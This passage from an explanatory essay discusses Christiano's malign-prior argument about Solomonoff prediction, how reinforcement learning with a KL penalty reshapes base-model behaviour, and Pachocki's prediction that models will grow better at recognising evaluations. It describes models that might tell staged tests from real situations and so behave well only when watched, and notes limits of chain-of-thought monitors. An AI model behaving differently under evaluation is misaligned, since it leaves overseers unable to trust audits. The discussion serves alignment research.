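Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't rule this out. It limits how often the predictor can fail to favour the correct next bit, but not when those failures happen, so one could come at the moment that matters most.

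In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) describes coming to take the argument more seriously. Solomonoff's predictor treats its observations as coming from outside and has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer in the world it predicts. It therefore needs some explanation of why its data come from a robot's camera and not from the inside of a star. The explanation could be that the data come from beings who simulate worlds to influence decision-makers, because such beings would focus on a viewpoint like the robot's.

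Wyeth still doubts that the argument works in practice. The simulated universe has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power to spare. Its inhabitants also have to care strongly about influencing other universes. And the hypothesis becomes less probable each time an important decision passes without interference.

A time limit weakens the argument because simulating a civilisation's evolution takes an enormous amount of computation. Belrose and Pope dismiss the comparison with neural networks for similar reasons. The earlier evidence that networks approximate Solomonoff's predictor is also weak. A review of Xu's essay responds that a predictor wouldn't need to simulate the other universe in detail. If it preferred simple explanations and could reason well enough, it might conclude that simulators were controlling its observations and act accordingly.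 This could be a problem for a much more capable system, but there is little reason to expect it in today's base models.

If Christiano is right, even a perfect compressor could give some of its weight to agents trying to influence the people who use it. For the simulator account, this has the surprising implication that better compression would not guarantee a predictor without goals of its own.

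### How post-training changes conduct

Reinforcement learning can change what a base model does without teaching it anything new about the world. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities. Belrose and Pope describe this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the starting point and the reward as evidence. If *r* is the reward for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

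base model's probability × *e*^(*r*/β).

Suppose a base model responds to a request for advice with useful advice 1% of the time, and otherwise writes something else, such as another forum post asking the same question. The developer gives useful advice a reward of 1 and everything else 0, with β = 0.1. This multiplies the odds of useful advice by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and raises its probability from 1% to 99.6%. If the developer had rewarded the forum posts instead, the same base model would hardly ever have given advice. The base model's pretraining loss is the same in both cases, so we can't predict from the loss which way the finished model will behave.

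Post-training also changes real models a great deal. Li and colleagues, for example, found fixed phrases in post-trained models' answers. The effects can extend well beyond the training examples. One case, from the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, is that assistants taught to follow instructions with English examples can also follow instructions in other languages.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the case for janus's view. Unlike in pretraining, what the model writes affects what comes next, so training can favour outputs for their consequences. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with this kind of training. A base model may therefore be able to represent many aims, while post-training strongly influences which of them the model acts on.

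Pachocki predicts that as loss falls, the main current methods of alignment auditing, which test whether a model behaves as intended, will work less well (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them. The compression argument suggests one reason for this. A model that can infer from a few lines what kind of document it is reading may also be able to tell a staged emergency from a real one. Good behaviour in the test would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

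Pachocki's proposed limits, which are based partly on loss, would therefore hold until developers can better understand and monitor models. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out. But a limit on pretraining loss would leave post-training unrestricted, as AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman points out in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Developers could keep changing a model's behavior and capabilities without crossing the limit.
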